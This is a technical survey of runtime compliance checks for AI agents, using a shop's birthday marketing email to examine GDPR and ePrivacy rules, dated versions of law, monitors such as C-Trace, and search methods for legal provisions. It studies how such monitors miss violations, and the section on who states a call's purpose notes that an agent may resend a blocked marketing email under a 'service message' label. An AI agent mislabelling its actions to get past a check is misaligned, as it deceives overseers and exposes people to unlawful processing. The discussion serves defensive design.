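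Newer systems add a language model, but a search for words like "shall" or "must" still misses many duties. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) extracts duties from rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On one proposed rule, a word-based search followed by a check with GPT-5 found 569 duties. A second, section-by-section pass found another 278, about a third of the total. The first pass typically missed duties in passive sentences and in definitions.

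The GDPR has the same feature. Article 5(1) sets out how personal data must be treated but doesn't say who must comply. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is the shop in the running example. A program that reads each paragraph alone would leave the addressee of Articles 5(1)(b) and 5(1)(c) blank.

The software could also assign a duty to the wrong party. *Who Gets Heeded?* checked 66 duties from another EPA rule and rated three as bad, all because the software had taken sentences beginning "EPA may publish" as duties of the companies that the agency regulates. That error rate is low, but the sample came from a single rule used in development, and nobody measured how many duties the software had missed.

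Mistaking an agency's power for a company's duty mostly causes false alarms. Missing a company's duty is worse for a compliance check. Article 13(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to ensure that certain other unsolicited marketing is not allowed. A program that discarded every provision addressed to governments would discard this one too, although national law turns it into a duty for the shop. Loading the national statute avoids the problem because it addresses companies directly.

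The format of an extraction task can also hide the conditions on a duty. In *EURO-5K* (2026), a test on reporting duties in EU law, the model receives one sentence and must copy out any duty it contains or answer "None". This is a reasonable way to find candidate duties, but a duty may have an exception in the next paragraph, which a second step has to add before anyone relies on the result.

Software may be unable to check even a correctly extracted duty. *From Regulation to Requirements* points out that a clause can bind an organisation without requiring any particular behaviour from its software, and that a clause without words like "shall" can still imply such a requirement. If the shop must train its staff, for instance, no tool call will show whether it has. A corpus for checking an agent should mark duties that software can't check, so that they don't produce a permanent "partial match".

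### Rebuilding the law as of a given day

An agent about to act usually needs the law currently in force. If a corpus holds only one undated copy of each provision, that copy may be out of date or may include an amendment that has not yet taken effect. For example, if the Digital Omnibus becomes law, the old wording of the provisions it amends will continue to apply until the new wording takes effect.

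Some checks also need older law, because whether an action is lawful can depend on an earlier event. Under Article 13(2), that event is the sale in which the shop obtained the customer's address.

de Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, proposes storing the law as a graph, which is a set of items joined by labelled links. Each provision has a permanent entry that never changes, such as "Article 6, opening text". Linked to it are its dated versions, each with the exact wording from that date. An amendment is an item of its own, linked to the version it ended and the version it created, so the program can also tell which law made the change.

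To find the wording of a provision in force on day D, the program takes the version with the latest start date on or before D. A repeal counts as a new version, so the program doesn't return repealed wording as current law.

The program rebuilds a whole law the same way, from the top down. It picks the version of the law for the requested date, follows that version's links to versions of its parts, and continues down to the smallest unit. Suppose an amendment of 14 September 1993 changes chapter 4 of a title first enacted on 5 October 1988. The graph gains new versions of chapter 4 and of the title. The new version of the title points to the new chapter 4 and to the existing 1988 versions of the other chapters. For 1 January 1990, the program follows the old version of the title and returns only 1988 text, while for 1 January 1994 it returns the amended chapter with the unchanged ones.

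Storing a new version of a unit only when its text changes saves storage and shows which parts changed. However, if each unit includes a copy of its parent text, the program must create new versions of every item in an article when lawmakers amend the article's opening sentence, even if the items' own words are the same.

Each version of a provision should have a separate field for the date it takes effect, because the date in its label may be different. In de Martim's main example, a constitutional amendment added housing to the list of social rights in Article 6. The new version is labelled 14 February 2000, the date of the amendment, but its description gives 15 February as the first day of validity. A lookup that relied on the label would apply the new text a day early. For a statute that takes effect months after its signature, the lookup would apply the text months early.

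de Martim reports no experiments, and recommends that people review the software's division of the text. The evidence that dated versions help comes from other work.

### Do models that search the law choose the right version?

Without stored dates, a search has little information to tell successive versions of an article apart. The versions may differ by a single number, so their embeddings are almost identical and a similarity score can't separate them. Three experiments from 2026 compared different ways of supplying the law.

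| Experiment | From memory | Search without dated versions | Search with dated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbler and colleagues: right article and figure, average of 11 models | 3.0% | 2.7% (current text only) | 98.3% |
| Prior and colleagues: right version applied, Claude Opus 4.5, questions on one older provision | 15.0% | 62.8% (web search) | 68.1% and 73.5% (two methods) |
| Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*: overlap with the true wording, out of 100 | 63.3 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 54.0 (best web search agent) | 96.7 |

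Cymbler and colleagues used 32,436 dated versions of French tax provisions and 209 questions, each about a rate or threshold at a given time. The two low scores are largely a product of the design, because the researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer from memory, and for all but one of the remaining questions the current text no longer contained the answer. The 98.3% score is more informative, since it shows that a model can find and use the right version when the question states the date. The questions also named the article in 84% of cases, which made the task easier.

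In a harder task from Prior and colleagues, the model gets 312 questions, each describing a legal case with a date in it, and has to work out which German provisions apply. In one question, the police order a blood test in March 2017 without asking a judge, a few months before an amendment allowed this for certain traffic offences. Software extracts the date from the question and removes every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The model then receives provisions chosen either by embedding or from the statute's table of contents.

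Filtering by date helped every model tested, but many errors remained. DeepSeek v3.2 applied the right version in only 47% to 48% of the questions on one older provision. Part of the difficulty was finding the right provision, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the legal basis fully right in 59% to 63% of these questions. Web search was less reliable than date filtering because it scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on events before late 2014 than on later ones.

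Fan and colleagues trained a small model to search 16 Chinese statutes in all their historical versions, each labelled with its period of validity. The table shows its results on reciting a named article as it stood in a given year. This task tests lookup more than legal judgement. On a separate set of case analysis questions, the model scored 46.1%, below the 50.0% that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored without any search. Other search agents included a date in their queries 97 to 227 times, and theirs did so 502 times on the main tests. A checker should therefore apply the date filter itself rather than rely on the model to include a date.

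In all three experiments, the question supplied the relevant date. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work it out themselves. The study collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Half of the cases still fell under the old law because the decisive events had happened before the change. Nine models read the facts of sampled cases and had to name the applicable provisions from memory.

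Every model scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. The models tended to apply the newer law, and lack of knowledge was not the main cause. They recognised whether a provision came from the old or the new law at least 88% of the time, and they answered over 80% of questions about the transition rules correctly. A short reminder to consider the timing of events raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 24% to 42% at its high reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from under 15% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 remained below 15%.

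A date filter can't correct this error, because it returns whatever matches the date it receives. For the birthday email, the program needs two dates. Today's date determines which rules the message must follow, including the rule that every message must offer a chance to object. The date of the sale may determine which rules applied when the shop collected the address. If the shop sends only today's date, the program will check an old checkout page against current law.

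## Describing the proposed action

A tool call contains only what the tool needs to run, so it lacks many facts that a legal check needs, such as the date of the sale. Whether the birthday email is lawful depends on why the shop is sending it, whose data it uses, where those data came from, and what the customer agreed to or refused beforehand. Software has to gather these facts from elsewhere, or record that it couldn't, before it searches for provisions.

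### From a raw call to a list of facts

In the running example, the agent proposes this call:

```
send_email(
  to = "anna@example.com",
  subject = "Happy birthday, Anna!",
  body = "Here is 15% off your next order. The code is valid all week."
)
```

The pending call doesn't identify Anna as a past customer or include her date of birth. The date still matters because the agent used it to pick her one step earlier, when it searched the customer database for people whose birthday is today. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a test of the data that agents collect, logs each call with the tool's name, its arguments and the value it returned. The pending call has no return value yet, but the earlier search's return value includes Anna's date of birth, which a program will miss if it reads only the pending call.

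A usable description looks more like this:

| Fact | Value | Where the program finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The shop | Mail account settings |
| Recipient | A private person, past customer | Customer database |
| Purpose | Direct marketing | The message and the shop's business |
| Data used | Email address, first name, date of birth | The call and the earlier search |
| Why the shop holds the date of birth | Age check | Record of the original collection |
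| Consent to marketing | None on record | Consent log |
| Objection to marketing | None on record | Opt-out list |
| Date of the sale | 14 May 2024 | Order record |
| Chance to refuse when the shop took the address | Unknown | Checkout page as it stood on 14 May 2024 |
| Way to refuse in this message | Unknown | Not in the body, but the mail server may add a footer |
| Products similar to the earlier purchase | Unknown | Order record and the terms of the discount code |

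The three unknowns all concern conditions of the exception for existing customers in Article 13(2) of the ePrivacy Directive. The text on EUR-Lex (2018), the EU's database of legislation, contains two more conditions that are easy to forget. The company that sends the email must be the one that obtained the address, and it must have done so in accordance with data protection law. A shop that bought Anna's address from another company can't use the exception.

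"None on record" means that the program searched and found nothing, while "unknown" means that nobody has looked or the source is missing. An empty record proves more about some facts than others. Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, so a shop with no record of consent should act as if it had no consent. An empty opt-out list is weaker evidence that Anna has not objected, because she may have objected by phone or letter without anyone recording it.

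Purpose is the hardest row to fill in. In *Inteligo Media*, the judgment on the Romanian legal newsletter, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an email can be direct marketing even when its commercial purpose shows only in the structure of the sender's offer. A judge model that received only the newsletter's text could reasonably have classified it as news, so the description has to include something about how the sender makes money.

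The description also needs a history for each item of data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the GDPR covers retrieving personal data for a new purpose, and that the new purpose must be compatible with the old one under Article 6(4). For Anna's email, that test applies to the birthday search, before anyone has written a message, so a company that checks only outgoing emails checks too late.

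### What a program does with an unknown

A language model can do much of this extraction. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses an agent's actions. A small model turns each action into a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. The model may use only information that the observed event supports, and it must enter "unknown" where it can't determine a value. The guardrail then applies fixed rules to the record to reach its decision.

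Entering "unknown" doesn't help if the rules mishandle it. VEPA's rules treat it like any other value. Suppose the shop writes a rule that allows a marketing email if the recipient's status is not "objected". If nobody has looked up Anna's status, the field contains "unknown", so the rule allows the email. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this and recommend adding "unknown" to the excluded values. Whoever writes the rules has to remember to do so every time a condition contains "not".

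They also state that their guarantees apply only after the record is filled in. The same record always produces the same decision, but the model that fills it in can make mistakes. If it enters "customer service" as the purpose of the birthday email, the rules will reach the same wrong answer every time. Their tests compared final decisions with the labels in three agent safety and security benchmarks, so the scores don't separately measure how often the record was right.

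### C-Trace

In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) apply the same idea to data protection law. Their system, C-Trace, logs the events in an agent's session and tests each new event against four GDPR principles before it takes effect.

Every event has one of six types: a message from the user, a message from the agent, a tool call, a tool's reply, a consent, or an erasure request. C-Trace labels each event e with two sets: C(e), the categories of data in it, such as an email address or an order number, and Π(e), the purposes it serves. It finds the categories with a set of text patterns. It takes the purposes from a policy file that somebody writes for each agent, and adds any others named in the user's request.

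One of the test agents serves a shop. Its policy file declares three purposes: support, sales and marketing. The file permits an email address and an order number for support and sales, but only an email address for marketing. It also assigns each tool to a purpose, for example `send_marketing_email` to marketing and `notify_customer` to support.

The four principles become four formulas, which logicians call predicates. In all of them, eᵢ is the event at position i in the log.

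If an event processes data for a purpose not covered by legitimate interest, consent for that purpose must have been given in an earlier event. Formally, for every data category c in C(eᵢ) and every purpose π in Π(eᵢ), processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ π ∉ LegInt ⇒ ∃ j < i : eⱼ = Consent(·, π, ⊤).

If an event uses personal data for some purpose, the log must already contain a consent for that purpose. Purposes in the set LegInt are exempt because the company relies on a legitimate interest, as the shop does for support.

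**Purpose limitation:** π ∈ D, for every purpose π in Π(eᵢ).

D is the set of purposes that the policy declares. An export to an analytics service fails if the policy doesn't mention analytics.

**Data minimisation:** C(eᵢ) ⊆ ⋃ necessary(π), taken over the purposes π in Π(eᵢ), whenever eᵢ is a tool call.

Each category of data in a call must be necessary for at least one of the call's purposes, so a refund call that includes a government ID number fails this requirement.

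**Erasure:** eᵢ = Erasure(·, s) ∧ j > i ⇒ ¬discloses(eⱼ, s).

Once person s has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose s's identifying data.

If an event violates a formula, C-Trace blocks it or, where the policy allows, removes the surplus data and tests the event again. Blocked events appear in a separate audit log for a human reviewer, but not in the log that later tests use.

C-Trace counts a consent only if the application itself recorded it, for example when a customer ticked a box. If a user writes that they agreed to marketing yesterday, C-Trace logs this as an ordinary message and still blocks the marketing email. This is the right choice, since anyone can type such a sentence, and the company would have to prove the consent later anyway. The drawback is that the application must load older consents into the log. Until it does, C-Trace treats a customer who opted in last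 year the same as one who never did.

### What the tests found

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. All four ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions not to refuse requests, so that the results would measure the monitor rather than the model's own refusals. The researchers ran the agents through 1,600 dialogues designed to provoke a violation of one of the four principles, some written by software and some built on published adversarial prompts. Another 400 dialogues were harmless, though half of those looked suspicious.

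With perfect extraction, no violation passed and no harmless dialogue raised an alarm. Without a monitor, the shop's agent broke the consent rule in every dialogue designed to make it do so. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for spotting personal data, let 98% of those violations through because it examines one event at a time and can't tell whether consent came earlier. This is good evidence that a check needs the history of events. The perfect score is less informative because, as Kahani and colleagues note, it follows by construction. The formulas catch every violation they define if every event carries the right notes.

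They then deleted data categories from the notes at random to measure missed violations, and added wrong ones to measure false alarms. The ranges below are across the four agents.

| Share of categories deleted or added | Consent violations missed | Undeclared purposes missed | Surplus data missed | Disclosures after erasure missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
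| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

The consent column follows the error rate closely because the formula for the consent rule applies only to events that contain personal data. A marketing email in the shop's policy needs one category, the email address. If the extractor misses it, the email appears to contain no personal data and passes without consent. A call with two surplus categories is safer because the extractor would have to miss both, which happens about once in a hundred times at a 10% error rate if the errors are independent. One simple repair would be to stop relying on text patterns where the tool already determines the category, as an email tool does by always using an address.

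The zeros in the column for undeclared purposes are not reassuring, because the experiment damaged only the data categories and left the purposes intact. It did not measure what happens when the program gets the purpose wrong, which is the more likely mistake in Anna's case.

Random deletion is also a milder test than real errors, because a real extractor tends to fail in the same way each time. Text patterns for dates won't match anything in "Happy birthday, Anna!", and they will fail in the same way on every other customer's birthday greeting that year. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the noise doesn't reproduce all the ways a real classifier fails, and they conclude that reliability depends more on the extractor than on the formulas.

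A fixed procedure, separate from the formulas, had decided which dialogues contained a violation. To check this procedure, Kahani and colleagues gave a second judge, again gpt-4o-mini, the text of the GDPR articles and had it label 251 of those violations. Its labels matched the procedure's in 88% of cases overall. The match was 100% for erasure, 99% for surplus data and 91% for purpose, but only 71% for consent. They attribute the low figure to real doubt about when a message through a support channel needs consent. That seems plausible, but it also means the headline result for consent rests on one reading of the law, which the judge's labels contradicted in more than a quarter of the cases.

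### A correct monitor with an incomplete rule

Suppose the birthday email goes through C-Trace as a call to the shop's marketing tool. The purpose is marketing, the data category is an email address, and the log contains no consent, so the consent rule blocks the email. The other three rules allow it because marketing is a declared purpose, an email address is necessary for it, and Anna never asked for her data to be erased.

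The block may be wrong, because C-Trace's formula does not include the existing-customer exception in Article 13(2). The policy could put marketing in the exempt set, but this would lift the consent requirement for strangers as well as customers. C-Trace also does not flag the more doubtful part of the email, which reuses a date of birth from an age check. The purpose rule compares the call with a list of purposes for the whole agent, not with the reason the shop collected a particular piece of data. Marketing is on the list, so the rule allows the reuse even if the extractor finds the date. The minimisation rule would catch the date in that case, but for a different reason.

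None of this is a programming error. Kahani and colleagues wrote the same policy in three languages, and the versions agreed on every trace they compared, 400 in one comparison and 720 in the other. The comparisons rule out a translation error, but they can't reveal a missing exception because all three versions lack it. Kahani and colleagues describe their formulas as one reasonable reading of the GDPR and let users replace them, so the gap can be fixed once somebody notices it.

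Review by lawyers may not catch such gaps. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) re-examined a formula for Article 7(1) that legal experts had helped to validate. It required a company to be able to prove consent only if the person consented at the same moment as the company used the data. In practice consent comes first, so the duty would almost never have arisen. Hublet and colleagues blame undocumented terms and a notation for time that even experts found too complex.

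Their consent formula also reveals a smaller problem in C-Trace. In their example, a website uses Alice's birthday for advertising, and the rule requires Alice to have already given that website consent for that purpose. C-Trace's formula has a dot where the person's name should be, so anyone's consent to marketing satisfies it. This hardly matters in a chat with one customer, but a mailing agent that works through ten thousand addresses in one session could treat the first customer's consent as everybody's.

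Neither formula has a clause for withdrawal, so a consent counts permanently once it is in the log, although the GDPR lets people withdraw it at any time. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) treats consent as something people grant and revoke over time, and criticises an earlier formalisation for leaving purpose out of consent.

A rule closer to the law for Anna's email would be

allowed(s) ⇒ V(s) ∨ K(s).

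V(s) is true if person s consented to this shop's marketing and has not withdrawn since. K(s) is true if every condition of Article 13(2) holds for s and this message. For Anna, V is false and K is unknown, so the result is unknown and the match is partial. C-Trace's formula can only be true or false, and it turns the same facts into a violation. That errs on the safe side, but the shop receives a flat refusal when it could have looked up an old checkout page. (Some parts of K, such as whether two products are similar, are a poor fit for code.)

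### Who says what the purpose is?

The easiest way to fill in the purpose is to have the agent supply it as another argument in the call, but this is also the least trustworthy way. The agent can make an honest mistake, as a publisher might by thinking of a newsletter as news. It can also have a reason to give the wrong purpose. If the check refuses an email labelled "marketing", an agent trying to finish its task may send the same email again as a "service message".

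C-Trace avoids this with a table that assigns each tool a fixed purpose. This works for a tool that does one thing, but `notify_customer` can send a discount as well as a delivery notice. If the birthday email goes out through that tool, its purpose is listed as support, which needs no consent, so the email passes unless the user's request mentioned marketing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, separates narrow tools, such as access to one platform, from general ones, such as a web browser. The problem is worse for general tools, because no fixed purpose covers everything a browser can do. Even sorting the tools is uncertain, since six human experts agreed with the study's model on only 72% of their labels.

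Another option is to take the purpose from the person who gave the instruction. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns each user request into a short-lived certificate that limits which tools the agent may use, so an agent asked to track a parcel can't send a newsletter. *MetaPermit* (2026) has a model grade how well each call fits the request, from "direct" to "misaligned", and treats the call as high risk if the model's output is unreadable. Both methods are useful against an agent that strays from its instructions, but they don't help much with Anna, because an employee told the agent to send birthday discounts and it is doing exactly that. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* also states that its certificate doesn't prove that later uses of the data fit a privacy purpose.

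A sensible compromise is to let the agent's statement add a purpose but never remove one. If the tool, the request or the text of the message suggests marketing, the program treats the email as marketing whatever the agent calls it. Adding a purpose makes the consent rule stricter, since C-Trace flags an event if any of its purposes lacks a consent. But it loosens the minimisation rule, which accepts data that are necessary for *any* of the purposes. Under the shop's policy, a marketing email containing an order number fails the minimisation rule, but it passes if the agent adds "support" to its purposes. For minimisation, the program should ignore purposes that only the agent or the user has supplied.

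*AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, covers AI agents in online advertising. It similarly tells organisations that depend on suppliers to get evidence about data sources and purposes, rather than rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. It adds that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent run the campaign.

The best evidence of a call's purpose may be the business process it belongs to. In *On Purpose and by Necessity*, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt proposed equating purpose with business process when auditing GDPR compliance. In the shop, a person would set up the birthday campaign as a marketing process, and every search and email in it would inherit that purpose, including the search for today's birthdays. The agent couldn't change the purpose by choosing another tool or another word. This requires the shop to know its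 own processes, and an agent that improvises may make calls outside all of them. The program should record the purpose of such a call as unknown.

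## Finding the provisions that may apply

A legal corpus can hold tens of thousands of provisions, and a judge model would take too long to compare every proposed action with all of them. A search therefore selects a few provisions for the model, often between 5 and 20. It can rank provisions by the words they share with the description of the action, by how similar their embeddings are to the description's, or by both.

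### Keywords, embeddings and re-ranking

BM25 is the standard keyword method. It adds up a score for every word t that the query q shares with a provision d:

score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avg))

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the provision d, |d| is the provision's length, and avg is the average length in the corpus. The weight idf(t) is high for words that few provisions contain. The setting k₁, often 1.2, reduces the advantage of repeated words, and b, often 0.75, reduces the advantage of long texts.

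Suppose a corpus has 1,000 provisions, of which 12 contain "marketing" and 50 contain "consent". One common formula for idf gives these words weights of 4.38 and 2.99. For the query "marketing email consent", Article 13(1) of the ePrivacy Directive scores 4.38 + 2.99 = 7.37 if it has average length and contains each of the two words once. The word "email" adds nothing because the directive uses the term "electronic mail". Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR is also relevant to the birthday email, but it scores zero because it contains none of the three query words.

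An embedding search can find a provision that shares no words with the query. It uses a dual encoder, a model that turns the query and each provision into embeddings separately. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the fraction depends only on their directions.

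Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, and a single number rarely has a plain meaning. The invented embeddings below have only three numbers, which represent marketing, email and personal data. The birthday email's embedding is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. Every provision's embedding in the table has length 5, so the cosine for Article 13(1) is (2×3 + 2×4 + 1×0) / (3×5) = 0.93.

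| Provision | Embedding (invented) | Cosine with the birthday email | Re-ranking score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive, Art. 13(1) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| A rule on advertising by post | (4, 0, 3) | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| GDPR, Art. 5(1)(b) | (0, 0, 5) | 0.33 | 0.90 |

A search that returns the top two provisions would include the postal rule, which has nothing to do with an email, and leave out Article 5(1)(b).

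Re-ranking corrects some of these mistakes. A slower model, often a cross-encoder, reads the description together with each provision that the search returned, and puts them in a new order. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, used a language model that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a text is relevant. They turned its raw scores for the two words into a number between 0 and 1:

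s = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

For example, raw scores of 2.2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give an s of 0.90. In the illustration, re-ranking moves Article 5(1)(b) above the postal rule, but only if the search returned at least three provisions.

Using two stages saves computation. Ge and colleagues, who matched single facts to Chinese criminal law, explain that a program can compute and store embeddings in advance when it encodes each text separately, but those embeddings capture only general features. Processing two texts together captures the details that matter to that pair, but the program has to repeat the work for every pair. This was practical in their study because they had at most 56 articles to choose from.

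### Recall at k

The usual measure for a search is recall at k, the share of the relevant provisions that appear among the top k results:

recall at k = (relevant provisions in the top k) / (all relevant provisions)

The table of labels for the birthday email lists six provisions. If the top ten results include four of them, recall at 10 is 4/6, or 67%.

The judge model labels pairs of an action and a provision, so a provision that the search missed gets no label at all. The record of the check will look the same as if the provision did not exist. Re-ranking doesn't help because it only reorders what the search found. Following cross-references can bring back a few missing provisions, and a judge model might remember a famous one such as Article 5 of the GDPR, but a company can't rely on either. In general,

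share of conflicts caught ≤ recall at k,

when recall refers to the provisions that the actions break. A perfect judge model behind a search with 60% recall will still miss four conflicts in ten.

The effect of a missed provision also depends on its kind. If the search misses Article 13(1), the check may miss a conflict. If the search finds Article 13(1) but misses the exception in Article 13(2), the check may raise a false alarm. Even a search that finds most provisions on average can often miss at least one. If six provisions apply to each action and the search finds each provision with probability 0.9, with independent misses, it finds all six for only 53% of actions.

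Returning more results (a larger k) raises recall, but each additional result adds less. Ngo and colleagues tested two embedding models on finding the earlier cases that Canadian judgments had cited. Recall was about 44% at k = 10, 57% at 20, 71% at 50 and 83% to 85% at 200. Even after returning 200 of the 1,848 candidate cases, more than a tenth of the collection, the models missed about a sixth of the cited cases.

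Combining methods can help with this. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, by Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, describes a system for the same task that pooled the top 1,000 results from BM25 with the top 1,000 from a dual encoder. On development data, the pool contained 99.1% of the cited cases. That pool is far too large for a judge model, so a second ranking that uses less compute has to cut it down, and most of the missed cases are lost at this step. The finished system returned five cases per query and found about a third of the cited cases.

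### What similarity measures

An email that breaks the consent rule and one that complies with it are both about email marketing, as is the rule. Both will score high, as they should in a search, but the score gives almost no information about which email is lawful.

"The recipient gave consent" and "the recipient gave no consent" differ by one word and lead to opposite legal results. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. All 56 scored between 0.83 and nearly 1.00, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups well.

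The check did even worse than it had on negation when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, and both differences are common in law.

Embeddings do contain some information about negation. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words, so a comparison of natural examples can't separate the effect of meaning from that of wording. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase closer to the original in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. But replacing the encoder did not repair the safety check on natural text. The test sets were small, with ten examples for each combination of conditions and a single annotator, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

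The same problem occurs in searches for one side of an argument. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) found that embedding models mostly matched texts by topic and returned many that took the wrong side. Further training reduced this error, but the models then returned more texts on the wrong topic. This would make the training a poor choice for a compliance check, because the judge model can detect when a provision points the other way but has no access to provisions that the search missed.

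### Tests of negation

The best-known test of negation in search is *NevIR* (2023). Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", and two queries, one for each document. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ordering succeeds 25% of the time. A system that ignores the negation can score far below that, because it tends to rank the same document first for both queries.

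van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models.

| Type of system | Pairs fully right | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 2.0% | TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25 |
| Several embeddings per text | 12.8–19.8% | ColBERTv1 |
| Dual encoders | 6.5–39.0% | GritLM-7B |
| Cross-encoders | 24.9–65.2% | Jina Reranker v2 |
| Language models that put a list in order | 11.4–77.3% | OpenAI's o3-mini |
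| People | 100% | |

These models are old, but the pattern follows from how they work. A dual encoder compresses a document into one embedding without access to the query, and a single "not" changes that embedding very little. A model that processes the query and document together can compare the negation with the query.

Training on NevIR's own negation examples raised dual encoders' scores to about 50% and a cross-encoder's to about 75%, but it made some models worse at ordinary search. One dual encoder stopped matching exact names and returned documents about other famous people. Only the cross-encoder also improved on a different test, in which the queries exclude something (for example, "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?").

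Newer embedding models have not removed the problem. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated statements to six search collections and measured the share of a topic's distinct points that appeared in the top 20 results. That share fell by 5 to 27 percentage points with BM25 and with two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Jina v5. Some of the fall was inevitable, because the top 20 results now had to cover the negated points as well as the original ones.

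Weak handling of negation can be harmless at the search step. *NevIR* makes this point about searches that don't need high precision, since they return similar documents whether or not the documents contain a negation. The shop wants both the ban in Article 13(1) and the exception in Article 13(2), and a search that can't tell them apart may well return both.

A search can miss a relevant provision when many similar ones fill the results. A corpus with the marketing rules of all 27 EU member states contains 27 versions of the same ban, which could take up the top 20 results and exclude the GDPR. The program should filter by territory and date before it searches. It should also never treat a similarity score as a sign that the email complies with a rule or breaks it.

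### The limits of a single embedding

Even without negation, there is a mathematical limit on what one embedding per text can do. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many numbers an embedding needs so that, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query can return that set.

Their argument starts with a safety margin. A query must score each document in its set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Two queries with different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. That means one can draw a ball of radius γ around each query without any overlap, and all of these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball grows with the power d of its radius, where d is the number of numbers in the embedding, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. There are C(n,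 k) possible sets of k documents, which gives

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

For 10,000 provisions and a margin of γ = 0.1, each embedding must have at least 33 numbers for a search to be able to return any set of 10 provisions, and at least 233 for any set of 100. Current models use roughly 1,000 to 4,000. These are lower bounds, and Weller and colleagues found that the true requirement was several times higher in small experiments where they optimised the embeddings directly. Even so, they estimated that, at best, embeddings with 1,024 numbers could handle every pair of documents in a collection of about four million. A legal corpus of ordinary size is well within that limit.

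Real models fail much earlier. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents such as "Jon likes apples" and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?". Each query has two right answers, drawn from the same 46 documents, which can form 1,035 different pairs. Leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to find 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. In a version with only those 46 documents, the best model found under 60% of the right documents in its top two results, although embeddings with 12 numbers can solve that version in principle.

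So the main cause is not a shortage of numbers. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that later studies reached the same conclusion about LIMIT and attributed the difficulty to failures of learning and to the right documents getting lost among many others.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. BM25 was almost perfect on LIMIT because the queries and documents use the same words. Replacing those words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut BM25's score on the small version by 89%, compared with 39% for the Qwen3 embedding model. A shop would see the same effect with "email" and "electronic mail". Storing several embeddings per text did better than storing one, and *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) proves this advantage mathematically. But storing several embeddings doesn't solve negation, as the NevIR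 scores show.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, solved the small version completely when it received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once. A company with a corpus of about a hundred provisions can likewise give the judge model all of them, which removes the risk of missing a provision at this step.

LIMIT is artificial, but legal provisions also combine in ways that their wording doesn't suggest. The birthday email involves a ban on unsolicited messages and a principle about reusing data, two texts that have little in common. A single embedding of the whole email has to lie close to both for the search to find them. Searching separately for each fact in the description makes the task easier.

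### How well searches find statutes

COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing, tests this step. One task in 2026 used 82 questions from the Japanese bar exam and the 725 articles of the Civil Code. For each question, a system had to return the relevant articles and answer yes or no.

| System | Recall | F2 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOWJ, run 1 | 100% | 0.22 | 95.1% |
| JNLP | 100% | 0.78 | 90.2% |
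| NOWJ, run 2 | 100% | 0.22 | 89.0% |
| codyrag | 100% | 0.18 | 85.4% |

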